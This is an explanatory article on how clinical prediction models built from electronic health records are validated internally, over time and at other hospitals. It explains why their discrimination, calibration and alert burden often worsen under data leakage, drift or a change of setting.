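# Internal and external validation of prediction models built on electronic health records, and why accuracy often falls at new hospitals

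## What these models predict and how their accuracy is measured

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the risk of a specific outcome. Hospitals use these models to estimate patients' risk of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), dying during their stay, or needing readmission soon after going home. Many models take their inputs directly from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's care, so a computer can estimate the risk for everyone on a ward each hour without anyone filling in a form.

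Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19, and observe that clinicians routinely use very few. They attribute this partly to developers often not testing their models fairly on the kind of patients the models are for. This testing matters because a model's accuracy depends on the patients it is used on, so the same model can predict well at the hospital that built it and poorly at another.

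### What a health record contains

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the records of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Most of the data is in coded fields: laboratory results, bacterial cultures, prescriptions, the doses staff gave, vital signs, orders for scans and consultations, moves between wards, and billing codes for diagnoses and procedures. The rest is prose, in doctors' discharge summaries and radiologists' reports, which can include information that the coded fields don't capture, such as why a doctor suspected an infection. Brown University counts 331,794 discharge summaries, from 145,915 patients, in the version that researchers can obtain.

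Electronic health record data are a by-product of care and billing. Johnson and colleagues call such routinely collected data "sporadic and noisy". Staff chart vital signs far more often in intensive care than on an ordinary ward, so the number of readings partly reflects how closely patients were watched. A blood test result appears only if someone ordered the test. Trained coders read the signed notes and then assign up to 39 diagnosis codes to a stay, with little incentive to rank them by medical importance. The billing code for sepsis therefore usually does not exist yet when doctors are still deciding whether a patient has the condition.

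### From records to an alert

Suppose a hospital wants early warning of sepsis on its general wards. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) advise teams to first define the patients, the outcome to predict, where the model will be used and by whom, and the decision it will inform. Here the patients might be all adults on those wards, and the decision might be whether to examine someone now, take blood cultures and start antibiotics early.

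The team then defines the outcome with a rule that a computer can apply to past admissions, because no field in the records reliably marks the hour sepsis began. The rule might combine signs of infection with a rise in the SOFA score, a scale of organ failure. It labels whether each patient had sepsis and, if so, when it began. The model learns to predict these labels, including any that the rule gets wrong.

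*The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) supplies terms for the timing of a prediction. The prediction time is when the model produces a risk. The predictors come from the observation window before it, and the outcome counts only if it occurs in the prediction window after it. Developers can also leave a gap, called the lead time, between the prediction time and the prediction window so that staff have time to act. A model might run at 08:00, use the previous 24 hours of data, and estimate the risk of sepsis between 10:00 and 22:00.

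These choices can greatly change the measured accuracy. Lauritsen and colleagues trained five algorithms on one dataset under four framings and scored them by AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they set the prediction time at a fixed interval before sepsis began, the best algorithm reached 0.906. When the model instead made predictions at regular intervals through the stay, the best reached 0.756. The higher figure is less useful because ward staff don't know when a patient is a fixed number of hours away from sepsis, and Lauritsen and colleagues conclude that their best-scoring version has little or no clinical value. Accuracy can also depend on how far ahead a model predicts. The scoping review *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* found that most models predicted between 30 minutes and 72 hours ahead, and that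 several were less accurate when predicting further ahead. In one case, AUROC fell from 0.88 at onset to 0.74 four hours earlier.

Every predictor must be available when the prediction is made. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the example of a model used before surgery, which cannot rely on anything staff record during the operation. Developers also have to consider whether other clinics collect the predictor. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of 75 prognostic models for multiple sclerosis, of which 44 used predictors unlikely to be measured in primary care or a standard hospital.

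Training then fits the model to past patients whose outcomes the team already knows. The simplest common form, logistic regression, adds up weighted predictors and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{LP}}{1+e^{LP}}, \qquad LP = \beta_0 + \beta_1X_1 + \beta_2X_2 + \dots$$

The X's are the patient's values, the β's are the weights estimated in training, and LP stands for "linear predictor". Riley and colleagues give a complete example with eight predictors, which estimates the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. It comes from data on 2,188 patients, 135 of whom died. For a 70-year-old man with a typical electrocardiogram change in four leads and none of the other risk factors, the formula gives a risk of 3%. If he also has low blood pressure, LP rises by 1.386, which multiplies his odds of dying by four and raises his risk to 11%. Random forests and neural networks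 replace the weighted sum with a much more flexible function, but they also produce an estimated risk.

To turn a predicted risk into an alert, a hospital needs a threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds, because it weighs missed cases against false alarms. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. At 5% the limit is nineteen, and at 40% it is three for every two true cases. When clinicians from several countries discussed the threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, they arrived at a range of 5% to 40%.

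### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. AUROC, which many papers call AUC or the c-statistic, is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. For example, if a model gives risks of 30% and 12% to two patients who developed sepsis, and 20%, 8% and 3% to three who did not, there are six pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The model ranks five of those pairs correctly (the exception is 12% against 20%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. There is no general pass mark. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might count as high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 where prediction is harder.

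AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, which had an AUROC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but every woman, including those almost certain to have cancer, would then fall below any sensible threshold for cancer surgery.

Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. Calibration-in-the-large compares the total number of events the model predicts with the number that occur. Among the 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted, so its predicted risks were too low overall.

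The calibration slope measures whether the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. It is the coefficient from a new logistic regression of the observed outcomes on the model's linear predictor (LP), and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones, while a slope above 1 means they are too close together. For example, if a model gives 100 patients a risk of 5% and another 100 a risk of 45%, it predicts 5 events in the first group and 45 in the second. If 10 and 40 occur instead, calibration-in-the-large is perfect because both totals are 50, but the slope is 0.65 because the predictions are too extreme.

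Something similar happened when Riley and colleagues applied the heart-attack model to 38,642 patients who were not used to develop it. Observed deaths were 1.01 times the predicted number and the AUROC was 0.81, but the calibration slope was 0.72, and the model overestimated risk for patients it placed above about 20%. How much such errors matter depends on how close they are to the threshold for treatment. Riley and colleagues point out that a doctor would probably treat patients at high and very high risk the same way, and that the model was well calibrated between 5% and 10%, where the predicted risk is more likely to affect the decision. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues imagine a clinic that suggests a biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If its model overestimates risk, many men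 will have biopsies they did not need.

### What an alert is worth

A threshold divides patients into four groups, according to whether the model flags them and whether they have the outcome. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had cancer and 296 did not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 414 of 578, or 72%.

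Sensitivity and specificity both start from the outcome, which nobody knows when the alert goes off. PPV starts from the alert, and is the number that matters to a nurse who has just received one and has to decide whether to drop everything else. It also depends heavily on how common the outcome is:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence})}$$

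Prevalence here means the share of patients who have the outcome. Nearly half the women in the ADNEX study had cancer, far more than the share of general ward patients who develop sepsis. Suppose a sepsis alert with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88 is used on 10,000 patients at each of two hospitals. At hospital A, 6.4% of patients develop sepsis, and at hospital B, 2% do.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
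|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 640 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 384 | 120 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,360 | 9,800 |
| Of these, flagged (12%) | 1,123 | 1,176 |
| All flagged patients | 1,507 | 1,296 |
| PPV | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Staff at hospital A respond to about four alerts for each real case, and staff at hospital B to about eleven. The alert has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals, and its AUROC could also be the same. But staff at hospital B respond to nearly as many alerts to find fewer than a third as many patients, and the alert still misses 40% of the hospital's sepsis cases. This calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to the other.

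### Internal, temporal and external validation

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as those its developers used to build it. Temporal validation tests it on patients from a later period. External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from another source, usually other hospitals. Authors disagree on how to classify temporal validation. Efthimiou and colleagues class it as internal, while Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and report that some treat it as a weak form of external validation. A paper that reports an "external validation" may therefore have tested the model only on later patients at the same hospital.

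The public dataset MIMIC comes from the Boston hospital alone. Version 3.1 covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 patients between 2008 and 2022, with free-text notes in a linked dataset (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). The eICU database covers 200,859 stays at 208 other US hospitals in 2014 and 2015 (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, 2018). Researchers can build a model on one dataset and test it on the other, but only with coded fields, because the eICU team removed the free-text notes to protect patients' privacy.

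## Validation inside one hospital: random splits, resampling and later time periods

A team that builds a model from its own hospital's records can first test it on those records, without anyone else's cooperation. Binuya and colleagues found that guidance papers treat such a test as the minimum for any new model. The methods differ mainly in which patients they hold back, which determines the faults they can detect.

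### Apparent performance and optimism

The crudest test scores a model on the same patients it was trained on. The result, called apparent performance, is usually better than the model's performance on new patients from the same population. This gap, called optimism, arises because training also fits the model to chance patterns in the sample that won't recur, which statisticians call overfitting. If three of the four patients with a rare blood type happened to develop sepsis, a flexible model can learn that the blood type predicts sepsis. It will then score well on those four patients and badly on the next four.

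Optimism shrinks as the sample grows. Collins and colleagues showed this with data from CRASH-2, a trial of 20,207 injured patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients and fitted a logistic regression to each, using four real predictors (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten columns of random noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. In the smallest samples, the apparent AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was much too high on average. In the largest samples, the optimism was negligible.

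### The single random split

The usual remedy is to test the model on patients who weren't used to build it. The team randomly assigns perhaps 70% of its patients to a training set and the other 30% to a test set, builds the model on the training set, and scores it on the test set without changing it further. Patterns that arose by chance in the training set don't improve that score.

In *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022) reviewed 62 studies of cancer models and found that 25 had used a split, more than any other method of internal validation. Statisticians discourage splitting the data because the model learns from fewer patients, which makes it worse than it could have been, and the test set is small, which makes the score imprecise. In these studies, the median validation set had 553 patients,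 50 of whom had the outcome. If a model scores an AUROC of 0.75 on a test set of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.83, which is too wide to tell a mediocre model from a good one.

Collins and colleagues repeated the CRASH-2 experiment with 70/30 splits. In small samples, the test-set AUROC varied widely between splits and was typically well below 0.815, because a model trained on 140 patients performs poorly. They also warn that a team unhappy with its result can keep re-splitting the data until it gets a lucky test set, and readers of the published paper see only that last split.

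Both objections weaken when the dataset is very large, as EHR datasets often are. With enough patients there is little overfitting to detect, and the test set is big enough to measure accuracy precisely. Collins and colleagues accept splitting as a practical choice when a model, such as a large neural network, takes too long to train repeatedly, though they point out that with so much data the apparent performance would be about right anyway. Whether a dataset is large enough depends on how many outcomes it contains, not how many patients. One German community hospital records sepsis in about 1.5% of its cases. A 30% test set drawn from 10,000 cases there would include about 45 with sepsis, fewer than the 100 that a common rule of thumb requires. A 30% test set drawn from the hospital's full dataset of 189,775 cases would include about 850.

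### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

Resampling methods use every patient for both building and testing the model. In k-fold cross-validation, the team randomly divides the patients into k equal groups, usually five or ten. With five groups, it builds a temporary model on groups 1 to 4 and scores it on group 5, then repeats the process until each group has been the test group once. The average of the five scores estimates the performance of the model the hospital keeps, which is a sixth one built on all the patients.

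The bootstrap estimates the optimism directly and subtracts it. The numbers in this example are invented:

1. The team builds its model on all 5,000 of its patients and scores it on the same 5,000. The apparent AUROC is 0.80.
2. It draws a new sample of 5,000 from those patients, putting each one back after drawing it. Some patients appear two or three times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
3. It builds a fresh model on this sample, repeating every step of the original procedure. The fresh model scores 0.82 on its own sample and 0.77 on the original 5,000 patients, an optimism of 0.05.
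4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, say 500 times. The second round might give 0.81 and 0.78, an optimism of 0.03. Over all the rounds the mean optimism is 0.04.
5. It subtracts the mean from the apparent figure: 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76.

Bootstrap validation works because each bootstrap sample relates to the original data roughly as the original data relate to the wider population. The team fits a model to each bootstrap sample and measures how much its performance drops on the original data, which gives an estimate of how much the real model's performance will drop in new patients. The same procedure gives a corrected calibration slope, which the team can use to shrink overconfident predictions towards the average. In the CRASH-2 experiment, the bootstrap estimate was closer than the split-sample estimate to the true value of 0.815.

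"Every step" in the third item includes choosing the predictors. Suppose a team screens 1,000 candidate predictors on all its patients, keeps the best ten, and then cross-validates only the final fit. The held-back patients were already used to choose the predictors, so the accuracy estimate is too high.

### How answers leak into the test set

Health records can reveal test-set outcomes to a model in other ways. Researchers call this leakage, and a large sample doesn't remove it.

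The simplest kind of leakage between training and test data arises because one patient can have many records. MIMIC-IV, for example, has an average of more than two discharge summaries for each patient who has any. If a team splits the summaries at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, a patient with three summaries has a 48% chance of appearing in both sets. Doctors also copy text from one note to the next, so the test set may contain paragraphs that the model saw in training, paired with the same outcome. The model can then score well on the test set by recognising patients from the training set.

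Randomly splitting records from the same patient across training and test sets can greatly exaggerate a method's benefit. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) covers intensive-care data in which analysts had filled each gap with the patient's last recorded value, a common practice known as carry-forward. This made records from the same patient much easier to match, raising the AUROC for matching from 0.916 to 0.993. When a random split put hours from the same patient in both the training and test sets, carry-forward appeared to improve prediction by 0.163, but the real benefit was 0.046. Splitting by patient avoids this problem by keeping all of a person's admissions, hours and notes on one side. The same rule applies to cross-validation groups and bootstrap draws.

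A second kind of leakage comes from predictors that staff recorded after the outcome, or after they suspected it. A model that predicts death during a hospital stay from that stay's billing codes will find codes for cardiac arrest and brain death, which coders add once the patient has left. A less obvious example is a sepsis model that uses antibiotics, which doctors may start because they already suspect sepsis. Splitting by patient doesn't prevent this leakage, because the same predictors appear in both the training and test records. Someone who knows how the hospital works has to check the predictors one by one. The German hospitals' study, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), describes such a review. Clinicians listed predictors whose link with the outcome was implausibly strong, and the team deleted them. Some typically appeared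 only after the condition had begun or a doctor had suspected it. Others were laboratory tests that had no bearing on the condition but that staff ordered only for high-risk patients.

Even when the timing is corrected, a harder problem remains, because predictors can reflect what clinicians already suspect. A blood culture ordered at 07:50 is available to a model that runs at 08:00, but the order shows that a doctor is already worried. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites work on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and records of care-team activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Their accuracy was close to that published for models using the full record. Such a model may rank patients very well but give staff little new information, and AUROC measures only the ranking.

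### What a random split cannot reveal

A random split makes the training and test sets alike except for chance differences, so it cannot show whether a model relies on patterns specific to that hospital. Suppose a hospital measures lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, only when a doctor suspects sepsis. The presence of a lactate result will predict sepsis equally well in the training and test sets, because the same doctors ordered the tests. It would predict sepsis much less well at a hospital that measures lactate in everyone who arrives by ambulance. A model can also rely on the local rule for labelling sepsis, the laboratory's equipment, the wording of nurses' templates and the mix of patients the hospital attracts, and a random split would miss this too.

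Cross-validation and the bootstrap have the same limitation as random splits, since they only resample the same records. All of these methods estimate how well the model would do on more patients from the same hospital, treated in the same way, in the same years. A score of 0.85 from a flawless bootstrap on half a million admissions is a precise estimate for that setting only. More data from the same hospital and period will narrow the confidence interval, but won't show how the model would do elsewhere or in later years.

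### Holding back a later period

Temporal validation tests a model developed on data from before a cut-off date on later data from the same hospital. This imitates what would have happened if the hospital had started using the model on that date.

Researchers who test a model on later patients must decide where to put the cut-off. Many teams reserve the most recent fifth of patients, but changes in the records are often a better guide. In the German study, staff at the second hospital, a specialist heart and diabetes centre, had made a sustained effort to recognise delirium, and recorded cases had risen sharply. The researchers suspected that many earlier cases had gone unlabelled, so they discarded that hospital's records from before 2017. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) describe earlier work on MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston data, in which the AUROC of models predicting death fell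 suddenly in 2008, when the hospital changed its record system. A test period that begins after such a change is a harder test than one that ends before it.

Splitting MIMIC-IV by time is difficult because its curators shift each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, so sorting by the printed date mixes past and future. However, the dataset also gives a three-year band of real calendar years for each patient. Using these bands, *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) trained and internally tested a model on 20,247 intensive-care stays from 2008 to 2016, and kept 6,142 stays from 2017–2019 and 4,753 from 2020–2022 for two later tests.

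The team also has to deal with patients who appear both before and after the cut-off. *Deep-Learning Analysis of Peripheral Blood Smear for Prediction of Acute Inflammatory States*, a study of blood-smear images, removed 692 examinations (30%) from the later period because they came from 337 patients already in the earlier one. Removing them tests the model only on new patients, but in practice it will also be used on returning patients, who tend to be chronically ill. If the hospital wants to know how the model will perform on all its patients, it can report results with and without the returning patients.

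Finally, validation on recent patients requires enough time for their outcomes to occur. *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons* describes models of readmission for people with type 2 diabetes, with 2,007 patients admitted between January and July 2024 held back for testing. The 30-day and 60-day models could be tested on this group, but the 365-day model could not, because a full year had not yet passed. The same limit applies to the training set, where it is easier to overlook. A team simulating a launch on 1 January 2023 could not have known by then whether a patient discharged in December 2022 would return within a year.

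Whether such a test counts as internal or external validation depends on which differences one considers important. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) count it as external because the patients are new and care may have changed since the model was built. Others call it only a weak form of external validation because only the time period differs, and some of the guidance that Binuya and colleagues reviewed treats it as another way of splitting one dataset. For Collins and colleagues, a time split made while building a model is internal validation, and a later check of a finished model is something more. An intermediate label fits best, because the patients and perhaps the treatments are new, but the building, laboratory, software and most of the staff are the same.

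Collins and colleagues go further and advise against time splits during development. A model trained on the older years may already be out of date when it is finished, while one trained on the newer years can only be tested on how it would have performed in the past. They prefer to build the model on all the data and examine whether its performance changes over the study period. This is sound advice for a small clinical dataset. A hospital with several hundred thousand admissions has enough data to hold back its last year, test the model on it, and then rebuild the model on everything.

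### Random and later-period tests on the same records

Several studies from 2026 tested models on the same data with both a random split and a split by time, so the difference between the two scores shows what the random split did not detect. The largest gaps are in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026). One task was to predict when a child in intensive care could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The researchers split the patients once at random and once by admission date, with the latest 20% as the test set.

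| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, latest 20% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.847 | 0.780 | 0.067 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.838 | 0.743 | 0.095 |
| GRU (neural network) | 0.836 | 0.753 | 0.083 |
| TCN (neural network) | 0.836 | 0.739 | 0.097 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.797 | 0.756 | 0.041 |

Both splits kept all of a patient's records on the same side, so leakage between those records can't explain the fall. The ranking also changed with the split. LightGBM came last of these five models on the random split but second on the later patients, while the three neural networks fell the most. A sixth model, a simple neural network, scored close to guessing on both splits.

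Not every comparison found such a fall. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasting patients' clinical assessments, close to 4% of entries changed in each of the three date ranges, and the model's performance relative to a one-line rule was much the same on a chronological split as on a random one. *Machine Learning–Based Survival Prediction Models for Young Patients With Gastric Cancer* did find that models performed better on a random split of the 2013–2015 patients than when trained on 2013–2014 and tested on 2015. The study attributes the gap to case mix, as the 2015 patients differed from the others in cancer stage. In the blood-smear study, most AUROCs barely changed between a test set from the earlier period and the later patients. Septic shock went from 0.829 to 0.838, and only diabetes fell noticeably, from 0.666 to 0.621.

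When the later period includes few patients, a model's accuracy can look better or worse than it really is. In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Transition to Functional Upper Limb Recovery*, a study of stroke rehabilitation, two of three models scored slightly higher on later patients than in cross-validation. The authors attributed this to chance, as the later groups had only about 60 patients each. The third model's AUROC fell by 0.102, but its later group included just five patients with the outcome, so this could also be due to chance.

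In these results, the loss in AUROC over a few years at one hospital ranges from nothing to about 0.1, depending on how much the patients and their care changed. They therefore don't give a standard amount to subtract from a random-split score.

### Calibration drift

Over longer periods, a model's predicted risks usually become inaccurate before its ranking of patients does. This growing mismatch between predicted and observed risk as patients and care change is called calibration drift.

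Sharon Davis and colleagues built models to predict hospital-acquired acute kidney injury using 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them on each later year up to 2012. AUROC stayed near 0.75 throughout, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting an average of 7.7% would have forecast about 24% too many cases by the end. AUROC can't reveal this overestimation because it depends only on the order of the predicted risks.

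*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) compared seven kinds of model, used to predict kidney injury and to predict death within 30 days of admission, on these veterans. Calibration deteriorated in all of them. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than ordinary regressions, and Davis concluded that regression models need more frequent checks. Their advantage over regression was clearest where the drift came from a changing mix of patients. A flexible model may handle such a change better if it has learned the risks of many types of patient.

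EuroSCORE, a European formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Its developers built it in 1999 from 14,781 patients. Van Calster and colleagues summarise a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, but 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, so the predicted rate had grown from about 1.4 to 2.7 times the true rate. AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

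Predicted risk rose because surgeons were operating on older and sicker patients, while observed deaths fell because surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers a complete national series from 2002 to 2016, shows the same pattern among patients aged 70 to 79, whose mean predicted risk rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while deaths fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. A hospital that judged its surgeons by comparing actual deaths with EuroSCORE's predictions would have rated nearly all of them excellent. In 2012 the developers replaced the formula with EuroSCORE II, based on 22,381 patients in 43 countries.

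Discrimination sometimes falls under drift. In *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning*, a study of intensive care, a kidney injury model's AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.70, although the readmission models lost only 0.01 to 0.03. Drift can also affect individual decisions when an alert has a fixed threshold. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 admissions and tested it on intensive-care patients from 2017–2019, with a threshold of 10%. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in 2008–2010.

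### Drift in the number of alerts

The 2024 German study followed six models, one each for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at each of two hospitals. Several of its authors work for Dedalus HealthCare, a hospital software company. The study used past records, not live predictions. It trained the models on earlier years and tested them on patients from 2018 to 2021 at one hospital and 2019 to 2021 at the other. In an earlier live test, the group's models had an average AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.948 on past records.

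AUROC was stable at both hospitals, with no statistically significant difference between any two years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and, at the community hospital, for delirium, but not for kidney injury. The suspected cause is changing coding habits, because the sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, whereas kidney injury was identified from laboratory values by a fixed rule.

At the community hospital, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the share with sepsis barely changed (1.67% and 1.66%). Even if the model had caught every case, its PPV would have been only about 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The study's explanation for the rise is that records had grown longer, with more observations per patient. At the heart centre, the sepsis alert rate stayed close to 13%.

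They conclude that the models' clinical usefulness had not declined, because a measure that weighs true alerts against false ones showed no significant change. But a non-significant change does not rule out a real decline, and nurses at the community hospital would still have had to answer 45% more sepsis alerts per patient. The AUROCs, most of them above 0.9, should also be read with some caution. Discharge codes don't record when a condition began, so the team scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record may already show that staff were treating the condition.

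Drift can also be sudden. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from its sepsis model, made by the record-system vendor Epic, three to four weeks after admitting its first covid-19 patient. Nurses had complained of too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts across four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the third week before each system's first covid-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients triggering one rose from 9% to 21%.

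Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the Michigan episode to a broken link between fever and bacterial sepsis, because many patients now had a fever from a virus. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That could explain the higher share of patients with alerts, though not the higher total. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were false. Even correct alerts may have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their response to them around bacterial infection.

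## External validation: testing a model at hospitals it has never seen

External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from a source that contributed nothing to building it. Only this kind of test can show how the model will do at a hospital with different doctors, equipment and record-keeping.

In *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) class a random split of the data as a weak form of internal validation, although researchers often call it external validation.

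### Another hospital, another country, another type of care

The smallest step in external validation is to test a model at another hospital in the same system or city. The developers of T-MACS, which estimates the chance of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain, built it at one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) use T-MACS to argue that a test is informative only about the kind of place it was done in. The Manchester results are the evidence a Manchester hospital needs, but a London hospital would need a new test, and a study of T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand offers little evidence for either city.

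Testing a model in another region or country usually changes more things at once. The heart-attack model described earlier was an exception. It was built on trial patients from the western United States and tested on 38,642 patients from the rest of the same trial. The same trial rules applied to both groups, so the test could not show how the model would do at a hospital that records things its own way.

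A difference in the type of care can affect a model's accuracy more than distance does. The Wells score for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, was developed in hospital outpatients, and 3% of those it rated low-risk had a clot. In general practice patients the figure was 12%, according to a study cited in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016). A family doctor who used a low score to rule out a clot would have been wrong for about one patient in eight. Researchers sometimes go further and test a model for adults on children, or a model for fatal events on non-fatal ones.

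Riley and colleagues advise researchers to state how closely the new patients resemble those used to develop the model. Testing on similar patients measures reproducibility, and a poor result suggests overfitting or another fault in the model. If the patients are different, the test measures transportability, and the model may do poorly only because it doesn't suit that population. Many studies aim to measure neither and use whatever dataset is available. Sperrin and colleagues report that in a review of covid-19 models, 35 external validations had a high risk of bias because of their choice of patients or data.

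### Borderline cases

A sister hospital that uses the same record software counts as external if none of its patients were in the training data. de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, counted seven hospitals in one Iowa group as separate test sites. Death rates there ranged from 4.3% to 9.1%, although the highest rate comes from six deaths among 66 patients. Sister hospitals often share software, order forms, note templates, laboratory methods and treatment protocols, so a model that relies on these shared features could predict well at all of them. The results are good evidence of how the model will perform at other hospitals in the group, but weak evidence for hospitals outside it.

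If a team refits the model to the new hospital's patients before testing it, the test measures the performance of a new model, not the original. The same is true of smaller changes, such as lowering every predicted risk to match the local death rate. These adjustments are often sensible, but the team should first report how the unchanged model performs, then test the adjusted model on patients whose data weren't used to adjust it.

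Sometimes the published model is incomplete. The Wang clinical model, published by a team in Wuhan, predicts death from covid-19 using age, high blood pressure and heart disease. The paper did not give the intercept (β₀ in the formula for LP), so de Jong and colleagues estimated it from a chart. An error in that estimate would leave the AUROC unchanged but distort the calibration results.

A hospital that supplied part of the training data is not external, even if the test uses different patients. One score in the covid-19 study was developed on Mexican national data, so de Jong and colleagues removed 3,120 of its development patients from the 28,176 in their Mexican dataset. This kept overfitting to those patients from inflating the score's measured accuracy. But the remaining patients came from the same reporting system in the same few weeks of spring 2020, so the Mexican result for that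 score is closer to an internal validation.

### Carrying out a study

Suppose a team at hospital B wants to test a sepsis model from hospital A. The team first freezes the model by fixing the weights, the rule for filling in missing values and the alert threshold. If the team changes the threshold after seeing the results, it has tuned the model to the test patients. The team should also record which version it tested. In a review of 78 external validation studies from 2010, it was often unclear whether a study had evaluated the original model or a simplified one.

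Next, the team matches each of the model's variables to a local one. Hospital A may store creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, while hospital B stores it in micromoles per litre, which gives numbers about 88 times larger. A matching error would look like a failure of the model, so the team should compare the distribution of each variable at the two hospitals before running the model.

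A new hospital may not record every variable a model needs. None of the datasets that de Jong and colleagues collected contained all the predictors for the eight models they tested. They could test the Wang clinical model, which needs only three predictors, in 24 cohorts, but they could test a laboratory model from the same Wuhan team, which needs eight, in only three cohorts. If hospital B does not measure a predictor, researchers can estimate the missing values statistically, but staff using the model in daily care would still lack them.

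The outcome definition and the prediction time must also match. Even death can be defined differently. For the Mexican score, de Jong and colleagues used death within 30 days where they had it and death in hospital where they didn't. A patient who goes home and dies on day 20 counts only under the first definition, and one who dies in hospital on day 40 counts only under the second. Definitions of sepsis can differ far more. If hospital A's model runs every hour, hospital B must test it every hour. Lauritsen and colleagues found that testing a model a fixed number of hours before sepsis began could greatly inflate the AUROC.

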